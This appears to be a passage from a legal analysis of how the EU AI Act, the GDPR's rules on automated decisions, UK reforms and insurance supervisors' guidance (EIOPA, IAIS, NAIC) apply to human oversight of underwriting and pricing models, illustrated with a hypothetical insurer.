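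Article 26 requires overseers to have training but prescribes no hours, syllabus or certificate. Because it lists training separately from competence, thirty years of underwriting experience is probably not enough on its own. The training should also cover the specific model being overseen. A general course on AI would not teach an underwriter that Halden's model treats a blank cholesterol field as zero.

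An overseer's authority must at least cover the powers in Article 14 to set aside or change a result and to stop the system. If an underwriter can overturn a refusal only with her manager's consent, the manager holds the authority and is the one who needs the training. DLA Piper describes a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The checklist covers whether operators have authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs, as well as escalation procedures and analysis of the causes of failures. It isn't written for insurers, but it is easier to apply than the word "authority" alone in the Act. An overseer's authority in practice also depends on her targets, her superiors and the cost of stopping sales.

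Support is the vaguest of these requirements and possibly the most expensive to meet. It could cover enough time per file, a doctor to consult, access to the data, and an analyst to run the figures. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so Halden may decide how to provide support, but it would be hard to argue that it may provide none. If Halden assigned one person to review all 5,000 automatic refusals alongside her normal work, she would have 20 files a day on top of her usual ten. She couldn't do that even if she were competent, trained and fully authorised.

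### Must one person be named?

The Act refers to overseers as "natural persons", in the plural, so an insurer can divide the work and doesn't have to name a single overseer. Underwriters might handle referrals and overrides while a senior actuary monitors the model as a whole. The insurer could also use a rota.

Assigning oversight to "the underwriting department" is more doubtful. A department is not a natural person, and an insurer can hardly show that its overseers have the necessary training if it can't say who they are. The insurer therefore seems to need an internal record of names, though the Act doesn't oblige it to publish them. If the work is divided, each person may also have authority over part of the process while nobody has authority to stop the model, a risk the Act does not address directly.

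The Act does not require the overseer to be independent of the team that built the model or of managers whose bonuses depend on sales, and it does not limit the overseer's caseload. Insurers could meet the letter of Article 26 with oversight arrangements of very different quality, and a supervisory authority would have to rely on the article's word "necessary" to argue that the worse ones fall short.

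### What the overseer has to work with

An overseer will learn much of what she knows about the model from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to describe in them the model's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions that may reduce that accuracy and the known risks to fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the provider must also give the model's performance for particular groups and specify the input data. The instructions must also include the oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting results.

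The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, which gives the provider considerable influence over the insurer's daily routine. If the instructions require a review of 2 per cent of refusals every month, Halden has to do it. If they do not cover sampling, Halden still has to appoint capable overseers, but a supervisor will find it harder to show exactly what Halden failed to do. Insurers therefore have reason to read the instructions before signing the contract.

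High-risk systems must also record events automatically. The Act specifies the contents of these logs in detail only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. An underwriting log must support tracing risks and monitoring the system, but no provision explicitly requires it to show who overrode a score or why. Without those entries, an insurer can't tell whether its underwriters' overrides were better than the model's scores.

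Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is very short for life cover, because few of the customers Halden accepts this year will die that soon, and Halden will need years of claims data to check whether the scores were right. A much longer period is arguably "appropriate", subject to the limits data protection law places on storing health data.

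An overseer who wants to test whether the model refuses too many people of one ethnic origin needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Since July, Article 4a has extended it to deployers, but only where processing the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain serious biases, and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The insurer must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The extension permits deployers to run such checks but does not require them to.

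### What the insurer owes the applicant

An insurer must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, whether the system makes the decision or only assists an underwriter (Article 26(11)). A sentence in the application form might be enough, since the Act prescribes no wording. The notice need not name the overseer or offer human review.

Before first using a high-risk system for life or health insurance, the deployer must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. Among private companies, Article 27 applies mainly to those that provide public services, but it also covers those that use models for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the insurer will do if those harms occur, including how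 people can complain. It must update the assessment when the facts change. It can reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, and since July it can refer to or copy from its data protection impact assessment.

The insurer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the supervising authority. Because the provider of an insurance model carries out its own conformity assessment under Article 43, without an outside body, the impact assessment could be the first document describing an insurer's oversight that a supervisor receives without asking for it. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Insurers will have to use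 the questionnaire once it is final.

Article 86 gives some applicants a right to an explanation after a decision. It applies when an insurer that deploys a high-risk system bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

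If Halden refused cover to the 42-year-old with high blood pressure from the first section, she would have a strong case for an explanation under Article 86. If it charged her €28 a month instead of €20, it could dispute whether the extra €8 is significant. A useful explanation would tell her that a model scored her risk at 1.4, that this triggered the loading automatically, and that her blood pressure accounted for most of it. She could then check whether the reading was right. But Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, or to a conversation with an underwriter who could make one.

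### Where existing insurance rules are enough

The AI Act takes account of insurers' existing duties under Solvency II in a few places, and Recital 158 confirms that insurers and reinsurers can benefit from these provisions.

A provider must normally set up a quality management system. A provider that is a financial institution meets most of that duty by following the governance rules in financial law, but it must still set up the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. It can keep its technical documentation and logs with the records that financial law already requires. A financial institution that deploys a system meets the duty to monitor it by following the same governance rules.

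The limits of this last concession are unclear. The paragraph on monitoring also requires deployers to suspend a system and alert the provider and the authority if they have reason to think its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify. The concession mentions only "the monitoring obligation". The narrower and probably safer reading is that an insurer can rely on Solvency II for routine monitoring but must still suspend and report as the Act requires.

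No such concession applies to Article 14 or to the duty to assign competent overseers, so these provisions do not support the actuaries' proposal that sign-off by the actuarial function should count as human oversight. Halden could still appoint overseers from its actuarial function, but they would need real power over the model and would have to monitor it in use. Signing off once a year would not be enough.

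### One insurer with two models

Suppose Halden buys a mortality score from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers and has claims data from many of them. Halden also builds its own machine-learning model to set premiums. The reinsurer is the provider of the score, and Halden is the deployer. Halden is both the provider and the deployer of the pricing model.

| Duty | Mortality score | Pricing model |
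|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight, test accuracy, assess conformity | Reinsurer | Halden |
| Write the instructions for use | Reinsurer | Halden |
| Follow the instructions and appoint overseers | Halden | Halden |
| Keep the logs | Whichever company controls them | Halden |
| Inform applicants, assess the impact, explain decisions | Halden | Halden |

The provider's work is specific to each product. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, stresses that a company's general risk management does not replace this work, and that technical documentation is harder to compile after development. For the pricing model, Halden's developers have to write instructions for Halden's own overseers. The written list of the model's weaknesses in these instructions will also help an actuary who takes over the model in 2031.

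Oversight of the pricing model will mostly take place before anyone applies for insurance. The overseer can correct a factor that overcharges people with asthma, refuse to release a new tariff or bring back the old one. The insurer's software also needs to let her correct one customer's premium without changing the whole tariff, because Article 14 requires the ability to override the system's output in any particular situation.

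Suppose the score Halden bought overstates the risk for people who take tablets for an underactive thyroid. An underwriter notices this in several referrals, and Halden's overseer confirms it in the totals. Halden can immediately refer all such applicants to underwriters. If it has reason to think the score endangers their fundamental rights, it must suspend the score and tell the reinsurer and the authority. The reinsurer must then investigate. If the score does not comply with the Act, the reinsurer must correct, withdraw or disable it and, where applicable, inform the other insurers that use it.

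Halden might prefer to correct the score by refitting it to Halden's own claims. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The reinsurer could avoid this problem by planning for local refitting from the start and describing it in the instructions. Halden would also become the provider if it sold the score to brokers under its own name, although the two companies can divide the work differently by contract.

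Halden should also check whether the reinsurer's instructions set the threshold for automatic acceptance. If they set it at 1.5, Halden must apply that figure. If they leave it open, Halden should be clear about which of its overseers may change it.

The division in the table may no longer hold if Halden feeds the mortality score into its pricing model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the two would probably count as parts of one high-risk system, with Halden as the provider of the whole. Halden would then need enough information about the score to vouch for it. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. A reinsurer may be reluctant to reveal how its score works, and the Act protects trade secrets, so these terms could be the hardest to negotiate.

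### Who enforces the rules, and the fines

Insurance supervisors will usually enforce these duties. Article 74(6) assigns enforcement to the authority that already supervises the financial institution, if the AI system is directly connected to its financial services. A member state can choose another authority as long as the two coordinate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the July amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This does not cover an insurer that builds a tool on another company's language model.

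Article 99, as adopted in 2024, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties or of the deployer's duties in Article 26. If Halden had a turnover of €600 million, the maximum would be €18 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. According to Orrick, the amendment extended tailored caps, among other measures, to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. At a turnover of €100 million, the lower figure would be €3 million.

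These fines apply to breaches of Article 26 but not of Articles 27 or 86, so the penalties for skipping the impact assessment or refusing an explanation depend on the rules each member state adopts. This seems a weakness, because those two duties are the most likely to expose poor oversight to an outsider.

### The missing standard and guidelines

A harmonised standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The plan had been to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one standard, and VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, describes it that way, but the drafters have since separated the subjects. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent out for comment in May, covers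 only logging.

DIN's published contents list suggests that the draft is more practical than the Act. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. At Halden, these could mean sampling last month's refusals, investigating a sudden jump in the refusal rate, and having someone watch a dashboard. One clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which is further evidence that the drafters do not expect a person to approve every output. Others cover overload, training material for overseers, and tests for automation bias. Having to test for this bias would require considerably more of a provider than displaying a warning on the screen.

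The draft costs at least €105.20. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how Europe makes these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An international standard on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was in preparation when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared.

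The quality management standard, EN 18286, is already official. The Commission announced its publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard is of limited help to insurers because their existing governance rules cover most of the quality management duty, but they must still take it into account.

A finished oversight standard would not settle how much authority or support an overseer needs, because the presumption of compliance would cover the design requirements, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The European Commission's guidelines might settle this. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidance during 2026 on the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and the division of responsibility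 between suppliers. In May the Commission still described the guidelines on requirements and obligations as future work, and they had apparently not appeared by early December.

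## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

The AI Act lets an insurer refuse an applicant without anyone reading her file, as long as competent people oversee the model. The GDPR separately limits individual decisions. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to one based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

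Article 22 applies to motor insurers as well as life insurers, and it can restrict even a decision made by a rules engine that falls outside the AI Act. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from judging human behaviour on automated processing alone, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

### The rule and its three exceptions

An insurer may make such a decision in only three situations:

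- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a right. Applicants do not have to claim the right, so a company can break the article even if nobody complains.

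Refusing life cover is close to the GDPR's example of a significant effect, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It is less clear that automatic refusal is "necessary" for a contract. Halden could argue that its ten underwriters can't read all 100,000 applications properly. That is a fair argument for automatic acceptances, but a much weaker one for the 5,000 automatic refusals. Having underwriters review those would add 20 files a day, so each underwriter would have twelve files a day instead of ten, and 37 minutes per file instead of 45.

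### The stricter condition for health data

Under Article 22(4), a company may base one of these decisions on health data only with the person's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It also needs suitable safeguards. A life insurer whose model uses an applicant's blood pressure therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone. It needs her explicit consent unless national law provides another route.

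Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if an automated decision is the only way to get a quote. Offering a slower route through an underwriter would help. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also wants consent to be specific. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), says a company must explain the logic and likely consequences of the decision when it asks for consent. A signature that lets Halden read medical records probably doesn't meet that standard.

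Replacing medical questions with other data may not avoid the condition. In the ICO's view, a company that sets out to infer someone's health is processing health data, no matter how unsure it is of the inference. Using a model to predict early death from shopping habits could easily count as processing health data.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

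The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act, so the loan applicant went to court. The court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that the word "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and that the calculation was automated profiling. The effect was significant because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

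The judges also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law provided one.

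The judgment is about credit scores, but little of its reasoning is specific to them. If Halden buys a mortality score from a reinsurer and automatically refuses everyone who scores above 4.0, then by the same reasoning the reinsurer has made an Article 22 decision about an applicant who may never have heard of the reinsurer.

A score of 3.7, which Halden refers to an underwriter, is harder to classify. The CJEU looked for automation in how the score was calculated, not in what the bank's staff did with it. An underwriter's involvement may therefore not protect the reinsurer if she nearly always follows the score. The CJEU did not set a percentage, but the score looks decisive if Halden's underwriters refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants in this range, and probably isn't if they read the files and refuse 600.

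The reinsurer would need its own exception. Article 22 mentions a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning a company that decides why and how to use personal data. The reinsurer could argue that Halden's policy is such a contract, and the ICO interprets the similar British wording this way in its draft. For health data, the applicant's explicit consent would also have to cover the reinsurer's scoring, so Halden's form should mention that scoring.

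Much depends on who runs the software. If Halden licenses a vendor's model and runs it on its own servers, the vendor may never handle an applicant's data, and Halden produces both the score and the decision. A reinsurer that calculates scores only on Halden's instructions also differs from SCHUFA, which was itself a controller.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the applicant can ask to know

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, which conflicted with the refusal.

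An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received a proper explanation, but the agency gave her nothing more. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should give her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year.

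The CJEU put more weight on whether she could understand the answer. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

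A company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

The 42-year-old's score of 1.4 added 40 per cent to her life insurance premium. If the decision falls under Article 22, a useful answer might be that a blood pressure reading of 130 instead of 150 would have lowered her score to 1.2 and halved the loading. Halden can work this out for an ensemble as well as for a GLM by rerunning the model with the lower reading.

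Halden needs to be able to rerun the model that produced the applicant's score. If the reinsurer operates the model, Halden's contract should require the reinsurer to help with this. Explaining the score with a simpler substitute model would be risky, because the CJEU asks for the principles actually applied. If the reinsurer's score is itself a decision, the applicant can also ask the reinsurer for an explanation.

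### What regulators mean by meaningful involvement

An insurer's own decision falls outside Article 22 if a person genuinely takes part in it. According to Rijo, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that this involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". A decision can therefore count as solely automated even if an employee clicked a button to approve it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft, gives a more practical test. The person involved should:

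- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a person to review every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The person must review the decision before the company applies it, and designing the system doesn't count as review. The company should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

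Misjudging whether a decision was made by a machine alone can lead to a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Halden, at a turnover of €600 million, the maximum would be €24 million. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. An insurer in a similar dispute would want records showing that someone reviewed the individual case in time.

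### Britain's replacement rules

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

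A British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This change matters to a motor insurer that uses no health data.

Life insurers gain much less, because the Act still restricts decisions based even partly on health data. One option is explicit consent, but it must cover all the personal data behind the decision, so using a credit report that the consent doesn't cover could be a problem. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of health data must meet a substantial public interest condition. The *Data Protection Act 2018* has such a condition for insurance, which expressly includes underwriting. A British life insurer may therefore be able to automate decisions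 without consent where an insurer in an EU country without a similar law could not.

The ICO's draft would also exclude systems that only apply a simple rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An insurer might argue that this exclusion covers a rule that refuses everyone over 70. That argument is much harder to make for a rules engine that weighs an applicant's blood pressure against her age and medical history, because the engine is evaluating her.

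The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement, and these would override the regulator's view.

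### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the July amendment to the AI Act. The November 2025 text would replace the "right" with a list of permitted decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would remove the main objection to Halden's automatic refusals. The proposal would keep the condition for health data, so a life insurer would still need consent or a suitable law.

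The Council postponed its vote on the package, due on 29 June 2026, because of disagreement over the content, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's update of 1 July. The original Article 22 was still in force in mid-October, when Rijo described it. Insurers should plan on the existing wording until the EU adopts a new one.

### Four reviewers

Suppose an underwriter at Halden accepts everything the model proposes. Her approval rate alone doesn't show whether she took part in the decisions, because the model might be right every time. The ICO's position in 2019 was that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The underwriter has taken part in a decision if she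 reads the cardiologist's letter, notes why it supports a refusal and then agrees with the model, but almost certainly not if she confirms the refusal after 40 seconds without opening the file.

An underwriter who has full authority to overturn the model but sees only its score fails the ICO's test, because she can't take into account the data behind the decision. She might find a score of 4.2 surprising, but she would have no basis for changing it. An underwriter who works from a machine-written summary is in a better position if she can open the original pages and does so when something looks odd.

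A third underwriter reads every proposed refusal properly, while software issues the prices. The refusals are human decisions, but the prices are not, even if an actuary approved the tariff last year. Article 22 applies to a price only if its effect is significant. The ICO's draft lists dynamic pricing and the evaluation and provision of insurance among the effects to consider. An extra €8 a month comes to €1,920 over a twenty-year policy, which an insurer could still call modest. A price three times the standard premium may shut an applicant out as effectively as a refusal. If Halden can't reliably tell which customers a price will seriously affect, the ICO would have it apply the safeguards to all of them.

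The fourth person sees a case only after the applicant complains. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this review human intervention rather than human involvement. The original decision remains solely automated even after the review, so Halden still needs a lawful basis for it, including the condition for health data. The reviewer can satisfy one of the required safeguards if she has the relevant data, considers any new evidence and has the power to change the result. Under the British draft, Halden normally has one month to respond.

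### Passing one law's test and failing the other's

Suppose Halden appoints a senior actuary to oversee its acceptance model. She understands its weaknesses, checks the refusal rate every day, reads a sample of refusals each month, and can reverse any decision or stop the model. Her oversight could well satisfy the AI Act's rules. But the 5,000 refusals are still solely automated, because she acts on most of them only in aggregate or after the applicant has received the answer. If the refusals rely on health data and Halden has neither explicit consent nor a law that permits its use, all 5,000 breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

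Halden could fix this by sending every proposed refusal to an experienced underwriter who reads the file and decides for herself. Those refusals would no longer be solely automated. But if Halden then removed the actuary, nobody would monitor the overall pattern of refusals or have the authority to stop the model, and Halden would breach its duty under the AI Act to assign effective oversight.

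## What insurance supervisors expect where no list decides

The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out most of what a general insurer does with AI, including motor and home pricing, so the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to those uses. Insurance law still requires the insurer to control its models, but it doesn't specify which ones need the most attention. Supervisors have therefore asked insurers to rank their models by risk and match the controls to the ranking. American state supervisors, who have no equivalent of the EU's list, have mostly done the same.

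### How EIOPA wants insurers to rank models

In the EU, the main text is EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* of 6 August 2025. It covers AI that is neither prohibited nor high-risk, at insurers and at intermediaries such as brokers. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how to apply existing law to AI, mainly Solvency II and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how companies design and sell insurance. The Opinion isn't binding and adds no requirements to these laws, which are binding.

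The Opinion uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so whether GLMs count is disputed here too. The answer matters much less than it does under the Act because, as EIOPA points out, insurance law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they are AI. A motor insurer whose GLM fell outside the definition would still have to control it.

The insurer first assesses how much each system could affect its customers and the insurer itself. On the customers' side, EIOPA wants it to consider:

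- how much data the system processes, and how sensitive the data are;
- how many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones;
- how far it can act autonomously;
- whether customers deal with it directly, or it only supports internal work that doesn't affect them;
- what harm it could do to an individual, such as discrimination;
- whether underwriting the product requires certain personal data, such as age;
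- whether the product is compulsory by law or important for financial inclusion.

The insurer considers whether it could keep operating if the system failed, and how an error could affect its finances, legal obligations and reputation.

The insurer then chooses controls to match the system's impact in six areas: fairness, data governance, record keeping, explainability, human oversight, and technical reliability and security. EIOPA expects "very limited" controls for a system with little impact and stricter controls for one with more, but it sets no weights, scores or thresholds. An annex gives examples of indicators, which EIOPA took from an expert group's 2021 report and does not intend as a checklist.

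### Three models at one insurer

Suppose Halden Life has a sister company, Halden General, which sells motor and home insurance and uses three models. An ensemble sets motor premiums for 400,000 drivers, partly from driving data their phones collect. An image model rates the condition of roofs from aerial photographs and passes the rating to an underwriter. A third forecasts how many customers will call next week, so that the call centre can plan shifts.

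The motor model should rank high because the law requires drivers to have the insurance, many drivers are affected, the data show where they go, and nobody reviews a price before the customer sees it. The call forecast belongs near the bottom because an error would at most keep a customer waiting. The roof model is harder to place. An underwriter sees each rating, but a wrong one could cause someone to lose home cover, which mortgage lenders usually require. Two careful insurers could rank it differently without contradicting the Opinion.

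EIOPA's criteria have one advantage over a fixed list. The AI Act classes a life pricing model with 500 customers as high-risk and leaves out a motor model with 400,000, while an insurer applying EIOPA's criteria would notice the motor model. But the insurer also pays for the controls. Halden General saves money on tests, records and staff every time it ranks a model one step lower, and a supervisor can't object until it learns of the ranking. EIOPA plans to examine how national authorities supervise these systems in August 2027, two years after publication. Until then, an insurer would do well to have someone outside the pricing team check the ranking and write down the reasons for it.

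A high ranking also means more record keeping. The Opinion's example of records for higher-risk uses includes the reasons for using AI, the staff who designed the model and their responsibilities, the choice of algorithm over its alternatives, and the level of performance considered satisfactory. For high-impact systems, the example adds the training data and every technical setting, including the seeds of the random number generator. An overseer can use these records to rebuild last year's model and check what it would have charged a driver who is complaining now.

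### Who oversees the model

EIOPA divides oversight among functions that an insurer already has under Solvency II or data protection law. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, and its members need to know enough about where the insurer uses it and what could go wrong. Compliance and internal audit verify that the insurer uses AI lawfully. The data protection officer does the same for personal data. The actuarial function is responsible for controls on AI within its remit, which includes the money set aside for future claims and an opinion on the underwriting policy.

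The insurer can add a committee, or an AI officer who advises all of these. It can outsource some of the oversight work but remains responsible for it, and the companies involved must be independent of each other. Policy documents should define everyone's role and the process for escalating problems. Relevant staff need training that fits their roles.

Unlike the AI Act, this arrangement recognises the actuarial function. It also fits how insurers work, because no single person can check the data, the law and the mathematics of a motor tariff. But the Opinion has no counterpart to Article 14's list of powers. Under the Opinion, insurers should have "appropriate guardrails" and escalation procedures, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to correct a customer's price or switch the model off. Halden General could have five functions involved with its motor ensemble and still have nobody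 with clear authority to stop it.

If an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects a customer, EIOPA expects the insurer to explain that influence in plain language when the customer asks. Drivers can therefore seek an explanation even though the AI Act's right to one doesn't apply to motor insurance, because it covers only high-risk systems. EIOPA thinks an insurer's ordinary complaints procedure will normally be enough for redress.

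### Can a person oversee what nobody can explain?

The most debatable idea in the Opinion is that insurers may compensate for a model's opacity with other measures, including more human oversight. Insurers should be able to explain the outcomes of their AI in a meaningful way, but EIOPA accepts that a full explanation is impossible for some systems, such as those that process images, video or text. Insurers may use the compensating measures for these systems if there is also no suitable alternative.

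Under the Opinion, outputs should be explainable partly so that staff can find bias, and human overseers should help find it. These expectations are in tension when an insurer uses an opaque model, because overseers must then do more without one of their main tools for finding bias.

Whether she can do it seems to depend on whether she can check the output without knowing how the model produced it. She can do this with the roof model. She opens the photograph, sees that the "damage" is a row of solar panels, and corrects the rating. She doesn't need to know which pixels misled the model. She can also check a blood pressure reading that a language model extracts from a doctor's letter, as long as she can open the letter.

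An underwriter can't check a motor premium against a photograph. Suppose the ensemble quotes one driver €740 and a neighbour €520. Waiting to see who has an accident doesn't help much, because about 95 of 100 drivers with a 5 per cent chance of claiming in a year will not claim, and with a 6 per cent chance about 94 will not. An underwriter who sees the €740 quote without reasons can only compare it with her own sense of what similar drivers usually pay. If the model is better at pricing than she is, that comparison will often mislead her.

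The totals are more informative. Say the model predicts that 5 per cent of some group will claim, and the true figure is 6 per cent. In a group of *n* drivers, the number who claim varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly

√(n × 0.05 × 0.95)

For 10,000 drivers, the standard deviation is about 22. The overseer expects 500 claimants and gets around 600, more than four standard deviations too many, so she can be confident that something is wrong with the model even if she can't see how it works. For 500 drivers, the standard deviation is about 5. She expects 25 claimants and gets around 30, which could easily be luck.

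So a person can oversee an unexplained pricing model in aggregate, provided that the group is large and that she thought of checking it. The lack of an explanation matters most for the second condition. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a driver can combine in more than a million ways, which is more than the number of drivers Halden General has. The ensemble might be wrong about people over 60 who have just moved house and drive mainly at night, and nobody would think of checking them. A GLM lists the combinations it uses, so an actuary at least knows which ones to check.

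EIOPA seems to have mostly cases like the roof example in mind. Its examples are images, video and text, and it limits the concession to uses without a suitable alternative. Motor pricing has one in the GLM. As a compromise, EIOPA suggests using the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, so that the tariff itself stays readable. An insurer that defended an opaque motor tariff by saying that an underwriter reviews the quotes would be reading the Opinion very broadly.

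Some controls don't depend on understanding the model. The Opinion mentions stronger guardrails and, for uses that could have a high impact, thorough testing before and after release. Halden General could, for example, require a referral to an underwriter whenever the ensemble's price differs from the GLM's by more than 15 per cent of the GLM's price. The limit would cap the damage from an undetected error, and the referrals would show the overseer where the two models disagree most.

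### The international standard setter

In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for supervisors, published an application paper on the supervision of AI. Application papers explain how supervisors can apply the existing Insurance Core Principles and don't create new standards. This one covers governance and accountability, robustness and security, transparency and explainability, and fairness and redress. EIOPA describes its Opinion as aligned with the IAIS's work, and the two documents cover largely the same subjects. The IAIS paper probably matters most in countries without AI legislation, where a supervisor can use it to question an insurer about an underwriting model under governance rules that don't mention AI.

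### The American model bulletin

States supervise insurance in the US, and the NAIC drafts model texts for them to adopt. It adopted its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* on 4 December 2023. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to a list from the NAIC (2026). Twenty of those states and the District did so in 2024, and the other four in 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own texts. The other 22 states, including Florida, are not on the list.

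The law firm Day Pitney (2024) found that Connecticut's version largely adopts the NAIC's text but notably adds an annual certification. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), the Connecticut Insurance Department reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions they make or support with AI. The law bans, for instance, unfair trade practices and rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, however the insurer developed them.

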